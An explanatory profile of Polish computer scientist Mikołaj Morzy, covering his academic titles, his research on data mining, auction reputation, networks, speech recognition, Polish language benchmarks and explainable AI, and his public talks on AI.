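# Mikołaj Morzy: career, research and public statements on AI

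## Who is Mikołaj Morzy, and how did his academic career develop?

Mikołaj Morzy is a Polish computer scientist at Poznań University of Technology (Politechnika Poznańska), where he rose from deputy dean to Dean of the Faculty of Computing and Telecommunications. He works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, and applies it mostly to written and spoken language. He also lectures on AI to general audiences.

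Another database researcher, Tadeusz Morzy, works at the same university. A citation to "Morzy" alone could refer to either of them, especially for older papers on databases.

### Degrees and posts abroad

Most of the dated facts about his early career come from his one-paragraph speaker biography for the European Economic Congress, *Mikołaj Morzy* (2019). According to it, he received his doctorate in 2004 and his D.Sc. in 2010, both from Poznań University of Technology. "D.Sc." is a common English rendering of the Polish habilitation, a degree above the doctorate. Speakers usually write such biographies themselves, but he has also signed an official notice with the higher degree before his name, which confirms the degree but not the year.

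The biography does not give his thesis titles or supervisor, but an early Polish-language paper gives an idea of his first field. In *Integracja technik eksploracji danych z systemem zarządzania bazą danych*, Morzy and Wojciechowski described how to build data mining (using algorithms to find regular patterns in large collections of data) into an ordinary commercial database.

He also worked at the University of Münster in Germany and Loyola University New Orleans. The European Economic Congress biography places both "in the past" as of 2019, but it gives no years and does not make clear whether these were short visits or regular jobs. From 2016 he combined his post in Poznań with applied work for Avaya, an American supplier of call-centre systems.

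### What the Polish titles mean

"Professor" can mean two different things in Poland, and Morzy's titles are easy to misread without knowing the ladder. Adam Hamrol, a mechanical engineer at the same university, climbed all of it, and Hamrol (2023), in *Załącznik do wniosku o nagrodę MEiN za całokształt dorobu*, set out the rungs with their dates:

| Year | Rung | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | magister inżynier (master's level, engineering) | professional title |
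| 1982 | doktor | academic degree |
| 1991 | doktor habilitowany | academic degree |
| 1999 | profesor | academic title |

To earn a doctorate, a candidate writes a dissertation under a supervisor, and reviewers then assess it. One engineer's career record at Poznań University of Technology lists one supervisor and two reviewers, one from Poznań and one from Warsaw, for a 2010 doctorate.

The habilitation comes later and requires more. Candidates must show achievements that contribute significantly to the development of their discipline, and they can submit a set of connected articles instead of one long thesis. Kołota, for example, submitted a series on modelling and controlling electroactive polymers (*Wykaz osiągnięć naukowych stanowiących znaczny wkład w rozwój określonej dyscypliny*, 2020).

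Most of the people who judge a habilitation come from other institutions. *Protokół z posiedzenia komisji habilitacyjnej* (2024), from Poznań University of Technology, records a mechanical engineering case in which the discipline's council appointed a committee of seven. The chair and all four reviewers came from other Polish universities, and only the secretary and one ordinary member worked in Poznań. Both cases followed a 2018 law, so the details of Morzy's own procedure in 2010 may have differed. Under either procedure, a habilitation certifies a researcher's independent record, unlike a doctorate, which certifies one supervised project.

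Morzy took six years to get from the first degree to the second. Hamrol took nine, and Tomasz Pajchrowski, a specialist in electric drives at the same university, took eleven, from 2005 to 2016. Morzy's six years looks fast by comparison, but three careers in different disciplines are a poor sample.

After the habilitation, a university can appoint an academic as a university professor (*profesor uczelni*), which is a post at that institution only. The title of professor is national, and the holder keeps it after changing employer. The university assessed Pajchrowski for the post of university professor in *Arkusz dla kandydata ze stopniem dr. hab. na stanowisko profesora uczelni* (2024), a form whose first heading covers the training of younger researchers (doctorates supervised and theses reviewed).

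The order of the abbreviations shows whether a Polish academic has the national title of professor or the post of university professor. Holders of the national title put "prof." at the front. For example, *Informacja o wyniku konkursu ogłoszonego na Politechnice Poznańskiej* (2026), a hiring notice from Morzy's faculty at Poznań University of Technology, lists the successful candidate as "prof. dr hab. inż." University professors put "prof." at the end, with the initials of their institution. In an earlier notice with the same title, Morzy (2023) signed as "Dr hab. inż. Mikołaj Morzy, prof. PP", where "inż." marks an engineer and "PP" stands for Politechnika Poznańska. So in September 2023 he had the habilitation and the university post, and did not use the national title. The "Associate Professor" in his 2019 biography is a fair English equivalent. Some English-language listings call him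 "Prof. Morzy", which is correct as a form of address but is not evidence that he has since received the national title.

### From deputy dean to dean

By 2019 Morzy was deputy dean for science at what was then the Faculty of Computing. His European Economic Congress biography lists his duties as scientific outreach, supervising the faculty's research projects, and managing doctoral studies.

The second of these was a large job. In a leaflet about the faculty, Poznań University of Technology (2021) counted 18 specialised laboratories and 29 projects since 2013 funded by Polish national funds, European structural funds and the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme, among other sources. The faculty also did research for companies. Andrzej Jaszkiewicz is listed as dean in the leaflet.

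The faculty later added telecommunications. In the summer of 2023, Morzy chaired the committee that filled a full-time research and teaching assistantship at its Institute of Multimedia Telecommunications. The committee recommended the only applicant. Morzy signed the notice of the result as committee chair and listed no faculty office, so it does not establish that he was already dean or that he was a member of the institute.

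The earliest dated listing of him as dean is from 2025, when he attended Falling Walls, a science gathering in Berlin. He therefore moved up to dean sometime between 2019 and 2025. The Falling Walls page *Mikołaj Morzy* lists him as Dean of the Faculty of Computing and Telecommunications and credits him with more than 100 scientific papers, a round number that probably came from Morzy himself.

### Teaching

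These biographies cover his teaching in less detail than his administrative work. The most concrete detail is that he was responsible for doctoral studies as deputy dean. This meant running the faculty's doctoral programme, so it doesn't show how many theses he supervised himself.

An undated biography on the event-listing site Meetup, from the announcement of a panel discussion at the university, presents him as an educator who wants to train "the next generation of AI experts" by encouraging innovative thinking and problem-solving. It names no course or student, so it is weak evidence of what he teaches, though it suggests how he, or whoever wrote it for him, wants the audience to see the job. He also helped to organise several editions of Poznań's Machine Learning Meetup, a community that had more than 600 members by 2019.

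## What did he study before turning to language?

Before he worked on language, Morzy worked on databases, then online auctions, then networks, with some overlap between the periods. *Mikolaj Morzy*, a publication list on csauthors.net, puts most of his database papers between 2002 and 2006, his auction papers between 2005 and 2009, and his network papers mostly in the 2010s.

### Reusing the results of old searches

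His first papers were about frequent itemsets. Suppose an analyst wants to find every combination of products that appears in more than 20% of a shop's purchases. The percentage of purchases that contain a combination is called its "support". The standard algorithm, Apriori, finds the frequent single products, builds candidate pairs from them, counts the pairs, builds triples from the frequent pairs, and so on. Every step needs another pass over the data, and in 2002 one search could take minutes or hours.

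Analysts also usually search more than once, changing the threshold or the date range after they see a result. *Materialized Views in Data Mining* (2002), by Czejdo, Morzy and colleagues, proposed saving the result of each search in the database as a "materialized view" and using it to answer later searches where possible.

In one of their examples, the saved search covers purchases of at least five items and keeps combinations with support above 30%. The new search covers all purchases, with a threshold of 50%. The system drops the saved combinations that don't reach the new threshold, then mines only the purchases with fewer than five items. Any combination above 50% overall must be above 50% in at least one of the two parts, so the two lists together contain every possible answer. One more pass over the data gives the exact counts.

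Whether this saves time depends on how the two searches differ. Zakrzewicz, Morzy and Wojciechowski calculated the disk reading required in six cases in *A Study on Answering a Data Mining Query Using a Materialized View* (2004). If a full search needs ten passes over the data, reuse reduces disk reading once the saved search covers about 10% of the data. If the new search lowers the threshold, reuse increases disk reading because the saved list is incomplete, and the system has to read it as well as make all ten passes.

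They then timed the promising cases on a real web log and on 148,000 artificial purchases. Reusing a saved search was faster than starting from scratch even when the saved search covered only 20% of the data. It could be slower when the saved search had used a much lower threshold, because the saved list was then huge.

Tadeusz Morzy, Wojciechowski and Zakrzewicz presented the idea of materialized data mining views in 2000, in *Fast Discovery of Sequential Patterns Using Materialized Data Mining Views*. Mikołaj Morzy joined a project that these Poznań colleagues had already started. Bogdan Czejdo was at Loyola University New Orleans, where Mikołaj Morzy also worked at some point, so the Loyola connection existed by 2002.

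Repeated disk reads would no longer matter much at this scale on current hardware. In the 2004 experiments, the algorithms could use at most 50 kB of the computer's 128 MB of memory. The artificial dataset contains about 4.4 million numbers, which any current phone can hold in memory.

### Finding records that contain a given set

Morzy wrote his doctoral thesis on database structures for this kind of mining. One such structure is the hierarchical bitmap index, which he published in 2003 with Tadeusz Morzy, Nanopoulos and Manolopoulos under a Greek-Polish research programme. It speeds up queries such as "which baskets contain both product 3 and product 14?" Ordinary databases of the time could store sets, but to answer such a query they had to scan every record or make several passes over a single-value index.

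In a shop with 16 products, for example, each basket can be written as 16 bits, with a 1 for every product in it. A basket with products 2, 3 and 14 becomes 0110 0000 0000 0100. A second level has one bit per block of four, which is 1 if the block contains anything, so here it is 1001. The index can then skip the two empty blocks. In a shop with 100,000 products nearly all the blocks are empty, which is why the number of products hardly affects the speed. The second level also speeds up searches. Any basket with products 3 and 14 must have something in the first and last blocks, so a search for them can reject a basket marked 1100 after one comparison.

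The four authors reported that their index was much faster than other set indexes. The main alternative was the inverted file, which keeps a list for each product of all the baskets that contain it. To find baskets with products 3 and 14, the system keeps the baskets that appear on both lists. Morzy tested the bitmap index again in 2005 with two Poznań colleagues, Andrzejewski and Królikowski. Andrzejewski and Tadeusz Morzy (2006), in *AISS*, cited that test as showing that inverted files beat every other method on subset queries, and they built their own new index on an inverted file. Terrovitis, Passas and colleagues (2006) did the same in Greece. That result applies only to subset queries, and the bitmap index also handled searches for similar sets.

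### Reputation in online auctions

Around 2005 Morzy and his colleagues started mining data from Allegro, the leading Polish auction site. Auction sites like eBay scored a user by counting the distinct partners who had left positive comments and subtracting those who had left negative ones. A dishonest seller could raise this score by registering fake buyers.

Morzy, Wojciechowski and Zakrzewicz, in *Intelligent Reputation Assessment for Participants of Web-based Customer-to-Customer Auctions* (2005), tried to fix this by using the whole network of trades. They adapted an idea from web search, where a page matters more if important pages link to it:

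1. Every buyer and seller starts with a credibility of 1.
2. Each buyer's credibility is split equally among the sellers that buyer has bought from.
3. Each seller's new total is split equally among that seller's buyers.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the numbers settle.
5. A seller's reputation is then three sums: the credibility of the buyers who left positive, neutral and negative comments.

They ran this on data covering 400,000 users and more than 2 million auctions, and credibility scores stabilized after a few rounds. They also simulated fraud. When a seller invented ten buyers, the fake buyers' credibility fell by the second round, and the seller lost credibility through trades with real buyers. A group of fake accounts that traded with each other also received a low score.

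If trades connect everyone into one network, credibility settles at a multiple of each person's number of trading partners, which is the measure Morzy and colleagues wanted to replace. They do not discuss this. Suppose everyone's credibility equals their number of partners. A buyer with four partners divides 4 among four sellers, giving each 1. Every seller receives 1 from each buyer, so their credibility still equals their number of partners. The real improvement comes from step 5, which weights comments so that ten positive ones from fake accounts with one partner each count only as much as one from a buyer with ten partners.

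In December 2005 Morzy presented a paper of his own, *New Algorithms for Mining the Reputation of Participants of Online Auctions*. An article with the same title appeared in the journal *Algorithmica* in 2008.

### What missing feedback means

Real buyers are also part of the problem, because they often keep quiet about bad sellers. Morzy worked with Adam Wierzbicki of the Polish-Japanese Institute of Information Technology in Warsaw on *The Sound of Silence* (2006), which looked at 656,376 Allegro auctions involving 10,000 buyers over six months. Buyers left comments on 69% of the auctions, and 98.4% of those comments were positive, while only 1% were negative. Morzy and Wierzbicki thought that many dissatisfied buyers said nothing because they feared a negative comment in return.

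Some people never leave comments, though, so their silence is not informative. The simplest test is whether a buyer usually comments: if so, a missing comment counts as a mild complaint. Morzy and Wierzbicki also proposed a finer test:

1. Write the buyer's history as a string, with 1 for a comment and 0 for silence, such as 010110.
2. Cut it into overlapping triples: 010, 101, 011, 110.
3. Count how often each of the eight possible triples occurs, which gives a list of eight numbers.
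4. Compare that list with the profile of someone who almost never comments, using cosine similarity (1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common).
5. If the similarity is high, ignore the silence. If it is low, treat the silence as a complaint.

The buyer in this example has a similarity of about 0.06, so the last silence counts against the seller. (The paper prints 0.09 and at one point states the rule in step 5 backwards, but its own formula and charts support the version here.)

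To test whether this would deter cheating, they simulated 40,000 auctions among 300 traders, about a third of whom cheated 60% of the time. In the realistic scenarios, traders reported 66% of good experiences but only 5% of bad ones. The table gives average payoffs, plus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the honest traders.

| Scenario | Honest traders' payoff | Cheats' payoff | Inequality among honest traders |
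| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone reports truthfully | 101.76 | 22.66 | 0.70 |
| Realistic reports, silence ignored | 96.45 | 54.20 | 0.51 |
| Realistic reports, silence weighted 0.05 | 99.08 | 23.03 | 0.75 |
| Realistic reports, silence weighted 0.1 | 100.40 | 23.52 | 0.67 |
| Realistic reports, silence weighted 0.2 | 100.74 | 22.64 | 0.74 |

Cheats earned more than twice as much when traders hid their bad experiences. Counting silence against a trader removed almost all of that gain, but it also made honest traders' payoffs more unequal than ignoring silence did. The authors attribute this inequality to bad luck, since an honest trader loses reputation when satisfied partners happen not to comment.

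I find the simulation more convincing than the test on real data. On Allegro, counting silence lowered the average reputation by 15% with the simple test and 17% with the finer one. But the data didn't include which sellers had actually behaved badly, so these drops don't show that the new scores were more accurate.

Two American researchers, Dellarocas and Wood, had the same idea at about the same time and gave their paper nearly the same title, *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*. They treated the problem as reporting bias, in which traders are more likely to report some outcomes than others, which distorts public feedback. They tried to estimate the real risk of a trade despite that bias, whereas Morzy and Wierzbicki subtracted a fixed penalty whose size they had to guess. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008) suggested that the idea could also apply to reviews of doctors,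 where patients may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

### Measuring networks

Morzy had already treated a market as a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by links, in his auction work. From 2010 he applied the same approach to online forums, email and scientific collaboration, and later he studied graphs in general.

His 2017 paper *On Measuring the Complexity of Networks: Kolmogorov Complexity versus Entropy* compares two ways to measure a network's complexity. Entropy measures how unpredictable some feature of the network is, such as the number of links per vertex. That entropy is zero if every vertex has two links and high if the numbers vary widely.

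Entropy is quick to compute, but *Low Algorithmic Complexity Entropy-deceiving Graphs* (2016), a paper by other researchers, describes how it can mislead. For example, a network might have vertices numbered 1 to 100, with a link between any two whose numbers add up to more than 100. Only two vertices have the same number of links, so the entropy is close to its maximum, even though one short sentence can describe the whole network.

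Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, so a network generated by a one-line rule scores low however varied it looks. But no algorithm can compute it exactly for every object, so researchers approximate it, for example by compressing a description of the network and measuring the size of the file, as in *Evaluating Network Inference Methods in Terms of Their Ability to Preserve the Topology and Complexity of Genetic Networks* (2015). A compressor can miss a simple rule, so a large compressed file does not prove that a network is complex.

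The following year Morzy worked on a different measure, graph energy, with Tomasz Kajdanowicz, a computer scientist in Wrocław. To compute it, write the network as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two vertices share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The energy is the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which the matrix stretches certain special vectors). For a triangle, the matrix is:

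| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 2), so one eigenvalue is 2. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (−1, 1, 0), so another is −1, and (1, 0, −1) gives −1 again. The energy is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Earlier research had mostly applied graph energy to small graphs, such as those of chemical compounds. In *Graph Energies of Egocentric Networks and Their Correlation with Vertex Centrality Measures*, Morzy and Kajdanowicz (2018) applied it to large networks, one neighbourhood at a time. An egocentric network consists of one vertex, its neighbours and the links among them. Morzy and Kajdanowicz found that the energy of this network correlates strongly with how central the vertex is in the whole network. In some artificial network models, this held for betweenness (how often the shortest routes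 between other vertices pass through the vertex) and eigencentrality (how well connected its neighbours are).

This could be useful because computing either measure exactly requires the entire network, which takes a lot of computation when the network is large, while a vertex's energy can be computed from its neighbourhood alone. But energy also tends to rise with the number of neighbours. For example, a vertex with four neighbours that aren't connected to each other has an energy of 4, and one with nine has an energy of 6. Central vertices usually have many neighbours too, so a plain count of neighbours would probably show some of the same correlation. Morzy and Kajdanowicz presented the result as opening the way to faster estimates of centrality, rather than as a finished algorithm.

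## What has his work on speech, language and explanation found?

Morzy's work on language began with studying telephone calls. Most of his speech papers came out of his work for the call-centre supplier Avaya or had co-authors he met there.

### From a phone call to a list of events

Mizgajski, Szymczak and colleagues (2019), in *Avaya Conversational Intelligence*, described a system that follows a call while it is still going on. Morzy is seventh of 17 authors, and the paper gives no breakdown of who built what. The system works in five stages:

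1. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into text. Avaya combined its own models with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, and could transcribe thousands of calls at once.
2. A second program adds punctuation and capital letters, and reorders the words where two people talk over each other.
3. The system looks for intents (what a speaker wants, such as cancelling a contract) and entities (names, dates, sums of money and so on).
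4. Rules written by the call centre combine these events. For example, a rule might raise a call's risk score if the customer mentions cancelling twice.
5. After the call, the software picks out key phrases and writes a summary.

Supervisors see the risky calls highlighted on a dashboard and can step in before the customer hangs up. Most rival products analysed recordings after the call.

Large language models could have corrected some of the misheard words, but they were too slow for live use at the time, according to *Towards Better Understanding of Spontaneous Conversations* (2019), another paper Morzy co-wrote. The intent recogniser therefore had to accept approximate matches. The 2019 description of the Avaya system claims high accuracy but gives no figures.

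### How many words do the systems get wrong?

The usual measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a customer says "I would like to book a room for next Friday", which is ten words, and the software writes "I would like to cook room for four next Friday". The software replaced "book", dropped "a" and added "four", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%.

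By 2020, researchers were reporting word error rates (WERs) of 2–3% on some standard tests. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, argued that these figures gave a false impression that speech recognition was mostly solved. Morzy is third of the nine authors. The team ran three commercial systems on 50 real call-centre calls, with 2.2 hours of speech about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecoms, and on two public collections of phone conversations, Switchboard and CallHome.

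| WER (%) | Call-centre calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| System 2 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 18.6 |
| System 3 | 16.5 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Best published result | – | 5 | 9 |

The commercial systems made about twice as many errors as the best published systems on the same public recordings. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers usually cut the audio into separate utterances before testing, while the commercial systems received five-minute chunks and had to detect the speech themselves. Research systems also learn which words are likely from the benchmark's own training data, while a commercial product has to handle any topic.

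IBM researchers pointed out another problem with Switchboard in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Of its 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the training data, so a system can score well partly by memorising their voices. In the same paper, a human transcriber had a WER of 6.8% on CallHome, less than half that of any of the three commercial systems.

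However, the call-centre calls were barely harder than CallHome; the difference was less than one percentage point for every system. The study is therefore good evidence that published scores overstated accuracy, but weaker evidence that real calls are harder than every benchmark. The topic of the call mattered more. WER ranged from 13.7% for one system on insurance calls to 23.3% for another on telecoms calls. Szymański and colleagues suggest that telecoms and booking calls were the hardest because they contain more dates, prices and names.

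Nobody outside the team can check the call-centre results, because for legal reasons the team could not release the recordings or name the three systems. Eight of the nine authors also listed Avaya as an employer, and Avaya had its own speech recogniser to sell.

Later measurements on Polish support the general point. *SpokesBiz* (2023), a paper about a collection of recorded Polish conversations, reported that OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 15.2% on student presentations with one speaker and 26% on podcasts in which several people discussed video games. Newer systems probably make fewer errors, so the exact rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between the two kinds of speech is a reason to distrust a single headline figure.

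### Why a good transcript can still lose the names

WER counts every word equally, so writing "the" for "a" raises it as much as writing "Monday" for "Friday", even though the second mistake could make a customer miss an appointment. Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues therefore studied named entity recognition (NER), the task of marking names, dates, amounts and similar items in a text, in *Why Aren’t We NER Yet?* (2023). Morzy is third of six authors. Four of his co-authors had also worked on the two Avaya papers, but by 2023 none of the team listed Avaya as an employer.

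They first tested NER on transcripts made by humans, to rule out speech recognition errors as the cause of any mistakes. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-Large, on OntoNotes, a collection of news, conversations and web text. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of the entities it marks that are correct with the share of real entities it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Entity type | OntoNotes | Switchboard | Earnings calls |
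| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Money | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Products | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The authors attribute the model's drop in performance to the disorder of spontaneous speech, with its repetitions and unfinished sentences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model did worst on earnings calls, in which company executives talk to investors. These were the least spontaneous of the conversations, and the authors themselves say they sound heavily scripted. The model had trained on OntoNotes, so part of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar topics and different labelling rules.

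In the second experiment, Microsoft's speech recogniser transcribed the 44 earnings calls, almost 40 hours of audio. The authors sorted the results by what had happened to the words inside each entity:

| Speech recognition error inside the entity | Correctly marked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63% |
| A word replaced | about 18% |
| A word added | 7% |
| A word left out | 0% |

The last row is true by definition, because the scoring rules do not allow a full match when a word is missing. The first row is the important one. Szymański and colleagues conclude from it that NER models fail on speech even when the speech recogniser makes no mistakes, and that these cases account for about half of all errors.

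But "no mistakes" refers only to the words inside the entity, and a wrong word nearby can also cause an error. In one of the paper's examples, the NER model recognises "half past one" as a time when it follows "at", but misses it when the speech recogniser writes "add" instead. The speech recogniser may therefore have caused some of the errors in the first row. The experiment on human transcripts is clearer evidence that the NER models also made errors of their own.

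The study used models that were standard before large language models replaced them for much of this work. A large language model can often guess from context that "man day may for teen" means Monday, May 14th, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. The problem did not disappear at once, though, and *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on transcripts that preserve entities, cites the study.

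### Polish benchmarks and medical misinformation

Morzy also helped to test language models on written Polish. English had GLUE, a set of tasks for comparing models, and Rybak, Mroczkowski and colleagues (2020), in *KLEJ*, made a Polish counterpart with nine tasks. (*Klej* is Polish for "glue". Its authors worked at Allegro, the auction site whose data Morzy had studied 15 years earlier.)

*This is the way* (2022), on which Morzy is tenth of twelve authors, extended KLEJ into a larger benchmark called LEPISZCZE ("binder"). The first run compared five language models on 13 datasets. The team also criticised parts of KLEJ, including its NER task, which they considered ill-defined. In that task the model reads a sentence whose entities are all of one type and chooses among six labels, such as "person", "place" or "no entity". It does not have to locate the names in the sentence, which is the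 main difficulty in real NER.

Despite the criticism, the task is still part of the Open PL LLM Leaderboard. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) reports scores on that leaderboard for two versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. Newer Polish benchmarks have also moved towards testing knowledge. For *LLMzSzŁ*, Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) collected almost 19,000 questions from Polish school and professional exams.

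Medical misinformation was a smaller line of work. The publication list *Mikolaj Morzy* includes a 2021 conference paper and a 2023 journal article, described in its title as an exploratory study, on helping medical experts detect misinformation more efficiently.

### Explaining a single prediction

In 2025 Morzy co-wrote two papers with Mateusz Gajewski of Poznań, Piotr Sankowski of Warsaw and others. One is about feature attribution, which gives each input of a model a share of the responsibility for its output.

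The most popular methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a bank's model gives loan applicants an average score of 100. For one applicant, the expected score is 130 if we know only her income, 90 if we know only her debts, and 150 if we know both. The contribution of each input depends on which we learn first, so the Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
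| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | +30 | +20 |
| Debts first | +60 | −10 |
| Shapley value | +45 | +5 |

The two values add up to 50, which is exactly how far she is above the average.

SHAP, the best-known of these methods, calculates the score as if her debts were unknown by filling in debts from other people in the data and averaging the results. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) object in *VARSHAP* that the explanation then depends on people who may be nothing like her. Morzy is the second of the paper's four authors.

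They showed this with three groups of invented patients. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome followed the formula Y = X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, they changed the formula for group C only. They then used SHAP to explain the prediction for a patient in the middle of group A, where the model behaved the same way in both datasets. SHAP gave X₂ a positive contribution in the first dataset and a negative one in the second.

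VARSHAP replaces the other patients with small random changes around the patient in question:

1. Vary all the inputs a little around their real values and measure the variance of the model's output, which is how much it moves around.
2. Fix one input at its real value and measure the variance again. The more it falls, the more that input matters.
3. Repeat this with every combination of other inputs already fixed, and average the falls using Shapley's weights.

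For the formula Y = X₁ + 0.2X₂, if each input varies with a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. Fixing X₁ removes 1 of this and fixing X₂ removes 0.04. (VARSHAP reports both with a minus sign, since the variance falls.)

Gajewski and colleagues use variance rather than, say, the average distance from the mean because they wanted a measure that treats rises and falls alike and adds up when two independent influences combine. If two coin flips each move the output up or down by 1, together they move it by 2 half the time and by 0 the other half. The average distance is 1 for each flip and still 1 for both together, while the average squared distance is 1 for each and 2 for both, so only the squared distance adds up. They prove that, up to scale, squaring is the only continuous function that meets both requirements.

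Because of the squaring, X₂ gets only a twenty-fifth of the attribution that X₁ gets, although it has a fifth of the effect. Squaring also removes the sign, so VARSHAP does not show whether the applicant's debts raised or lowered her score, which is a serious omission for someone refused a loan.

VARSHAP is also less independent of the wider data than the paper suggests. It randomly changes each input by an amount that depends on how much that input varies across the whole training set. If the bank adds a group of customers with very high incomes to that set, VARSHAP will vary our applicant's income more and give it a larger attribution, even though nothing about her or the model has changed. The patient experiment did not test this, because it changed only the outcome formula for group C.

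The authors then compared eight versions of VARSHAP, SHAP and LIME (an older method that fits a simple linear model around each case) on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data. The best VARSHAP versions had an average rank of 3.39, ahead of the best SHAP version at 3.74 and the best LIME version at 5.51.

VARSHAP's lead over SHAP is small and depends on what one wants from an explanation. VARSHAP did best on most measures of stability and all measures of conciseness. Squaring probably helps with conciseness because it shrinks small attributions towards zero. SHAP ranked first on all three main measures of whether the inputs marked as important drive the model's output. According to the paper's text, VARSHAP leads on one of these, but the results table lists SHAP at 2.00 and VARSHAP at 2.50 or worse.

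### Finding causes in data

Feature attribution describes what a model responds to, which may differ from the actual causes in the world. Causal discovery tries to infer those causes from data and draws them as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) tested neural network methods for causal discovery. Morzy is the fourth of six authors, and Olko and Gajewski are joint first authors.

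Most such methods assume "faithfulness", meaning that if the graph connects two variables, the data will show a statistical link between them. This can fail when two effects cancel out. Suppose exercise takes 2 kg off people's weight directly, but also makes them hungrier, which puts 2 kg back on. The data would then show no overall link between exercise and weight, even though exercise affects weight.

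Exact cancellation almost never happens, but the practical problem is near-cancellation, which leaves a link too weak to detect. With 1,000 people, random noise in a correlation is about 0.03, so a real correlation of 0.03 is easy to miss. Researchers therefore use a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, which requires every real link to be stronger than a threshold λ.

Large graphs rarely meet this condition because one weak link breaks it and there are so many links to check. A method must check each pair of variables while holding every possible set of the others fixed. That makes 240 correlations with six variables and 11,520 with ten. Olko and colleagues found that even among sparse six-variable graphs, only about half met a threshold of 0.03, and about 20% met 0.1.

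To see how much this matters, they gave neural networks every advantage. They generated 90 datasets from graphs with only five variables, trained a separate network for each variable and each possible set of causes, and then scored every possible graph, so that a poor search could not explain a failure. (Data of this kind can't always settle the direction of an arrow, so they accepted any graph that implies the same statistical links as the true one.)

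| Samples | Graphs recovered, out of 90 |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

More than tripling the number of samples from 2,500 recovered one more graph. The datasets that needed 8,000 samples all had an estimated λ below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 had a λ of around 0.2.

The team also tested four published methods on graphs with 5, 10 and 30 variables. The best F1 scores for finding the right arrows were 0.85, 0.61 and 0.73. Olko and colleagues write that all the methods got more than half of the arrows wrong, which seems to conflict with the 0.85. On the ten-variable graphs, extra data stopped helping two of the methods after 250 and about 800 samples.

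They conclude that the field needs a "paradigm shift" and that better versions of the current methods will not be enough. The evidence for a serious obstacle is good, but the conclusion goes further. Across 90 ten-variable datasets, the correlation between λ and the methods' errors was −0.46, so weak links explain some of the failures but leave much unexplained. All the data came from randomly generated networks, and real systems may contain fewer near-cancellations. The authors tested only passive observations, and they acknowledge that experiments, in which researchers change one variable and watch the others, might remove the need for the faithfulness assumption.

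### A doctoral topic for 2026

Morzy's most recent listed project is a proposed doctoral thesis on "self-adaptive curriculum learning". He offers to supervise it in Szkoła Doktorska PP's *Zgłoszone tematyki badawcze w ramach rekrutacji do Szkoły Doktorskiej PP*, the university's list of doctoral topics for 2026/27. In curriculum learning, a model trains on easier examples before harder ones. Morzy co-wrote a conference paper on the idea in 2021. Under the new topic, the training process would itself learn how finely the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes, should distinguish between them.

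## How did he become a public speaker on AI, and what has he said?

Morzy was giving public talks about AI several years before ChatGPT made it a popular subject. According to his European Economic Congress biography, by 2019 he had lectured on machine learning at two TEDx events, in Poznań and Bydgoszcz, and helped to organise Poznań's Machine Learning Meetup. TEDx events use the TED conference format, but local volunteers run them with only general guidance from TED, so the invitations are a sign of his reputation in the region rather than of selection by TED.

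The congress, a large annual business conference in Katowice, gave him an audience beyond programmers. Its archived page lists no session under his name, so his subject there is unknown.

### Talks about work and education

Class Central lists a video of a talk he gave at TEDxMickiewiczHighSchool, *So Good That AI Can't Replace You*. The entry has no date, so this may be one of the two earlier TEDx talks or a later one. The Polish title addresses the listeners directly and sounds like career advice to become so good at something that nobody can replace them with AI. It also resembles the title of Cal Newport's career guide *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, which recommends building rare skills, but the resemblance doesn't show that Morzy made the same argument.

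The missing date matters for judging any such advice. In 2019, AI programming tools mostly suggested the next few words or lines of code. AI agents now write whole programs, so a pupil who chose programming as a safe career then would face a very different job market today.

Morzy also sat on a panel called "How AI Is Changing Everything", held in English at his university. The topics listed in the Meetup announcement were how people will use AI, how society will change, and what will happen to jobs and education. The other panellists were Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer of the advertising group WPP, and Kacper Łodzikowski, head of AI at the education company Pearson. Anna Proch, an entrepreneur, moderated.

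Hulme also gave the main talk, on AI agents in business, which suggests that the event took place in 2024 or later. The announcement includes the panel's questions but not the answers. According to his biography there, Morzy hopes for "ethically and socially responsible" AI, which almost anyone in the field could support, whatever they think about AI's risks.

### How a shop's suggestions can work against its customers

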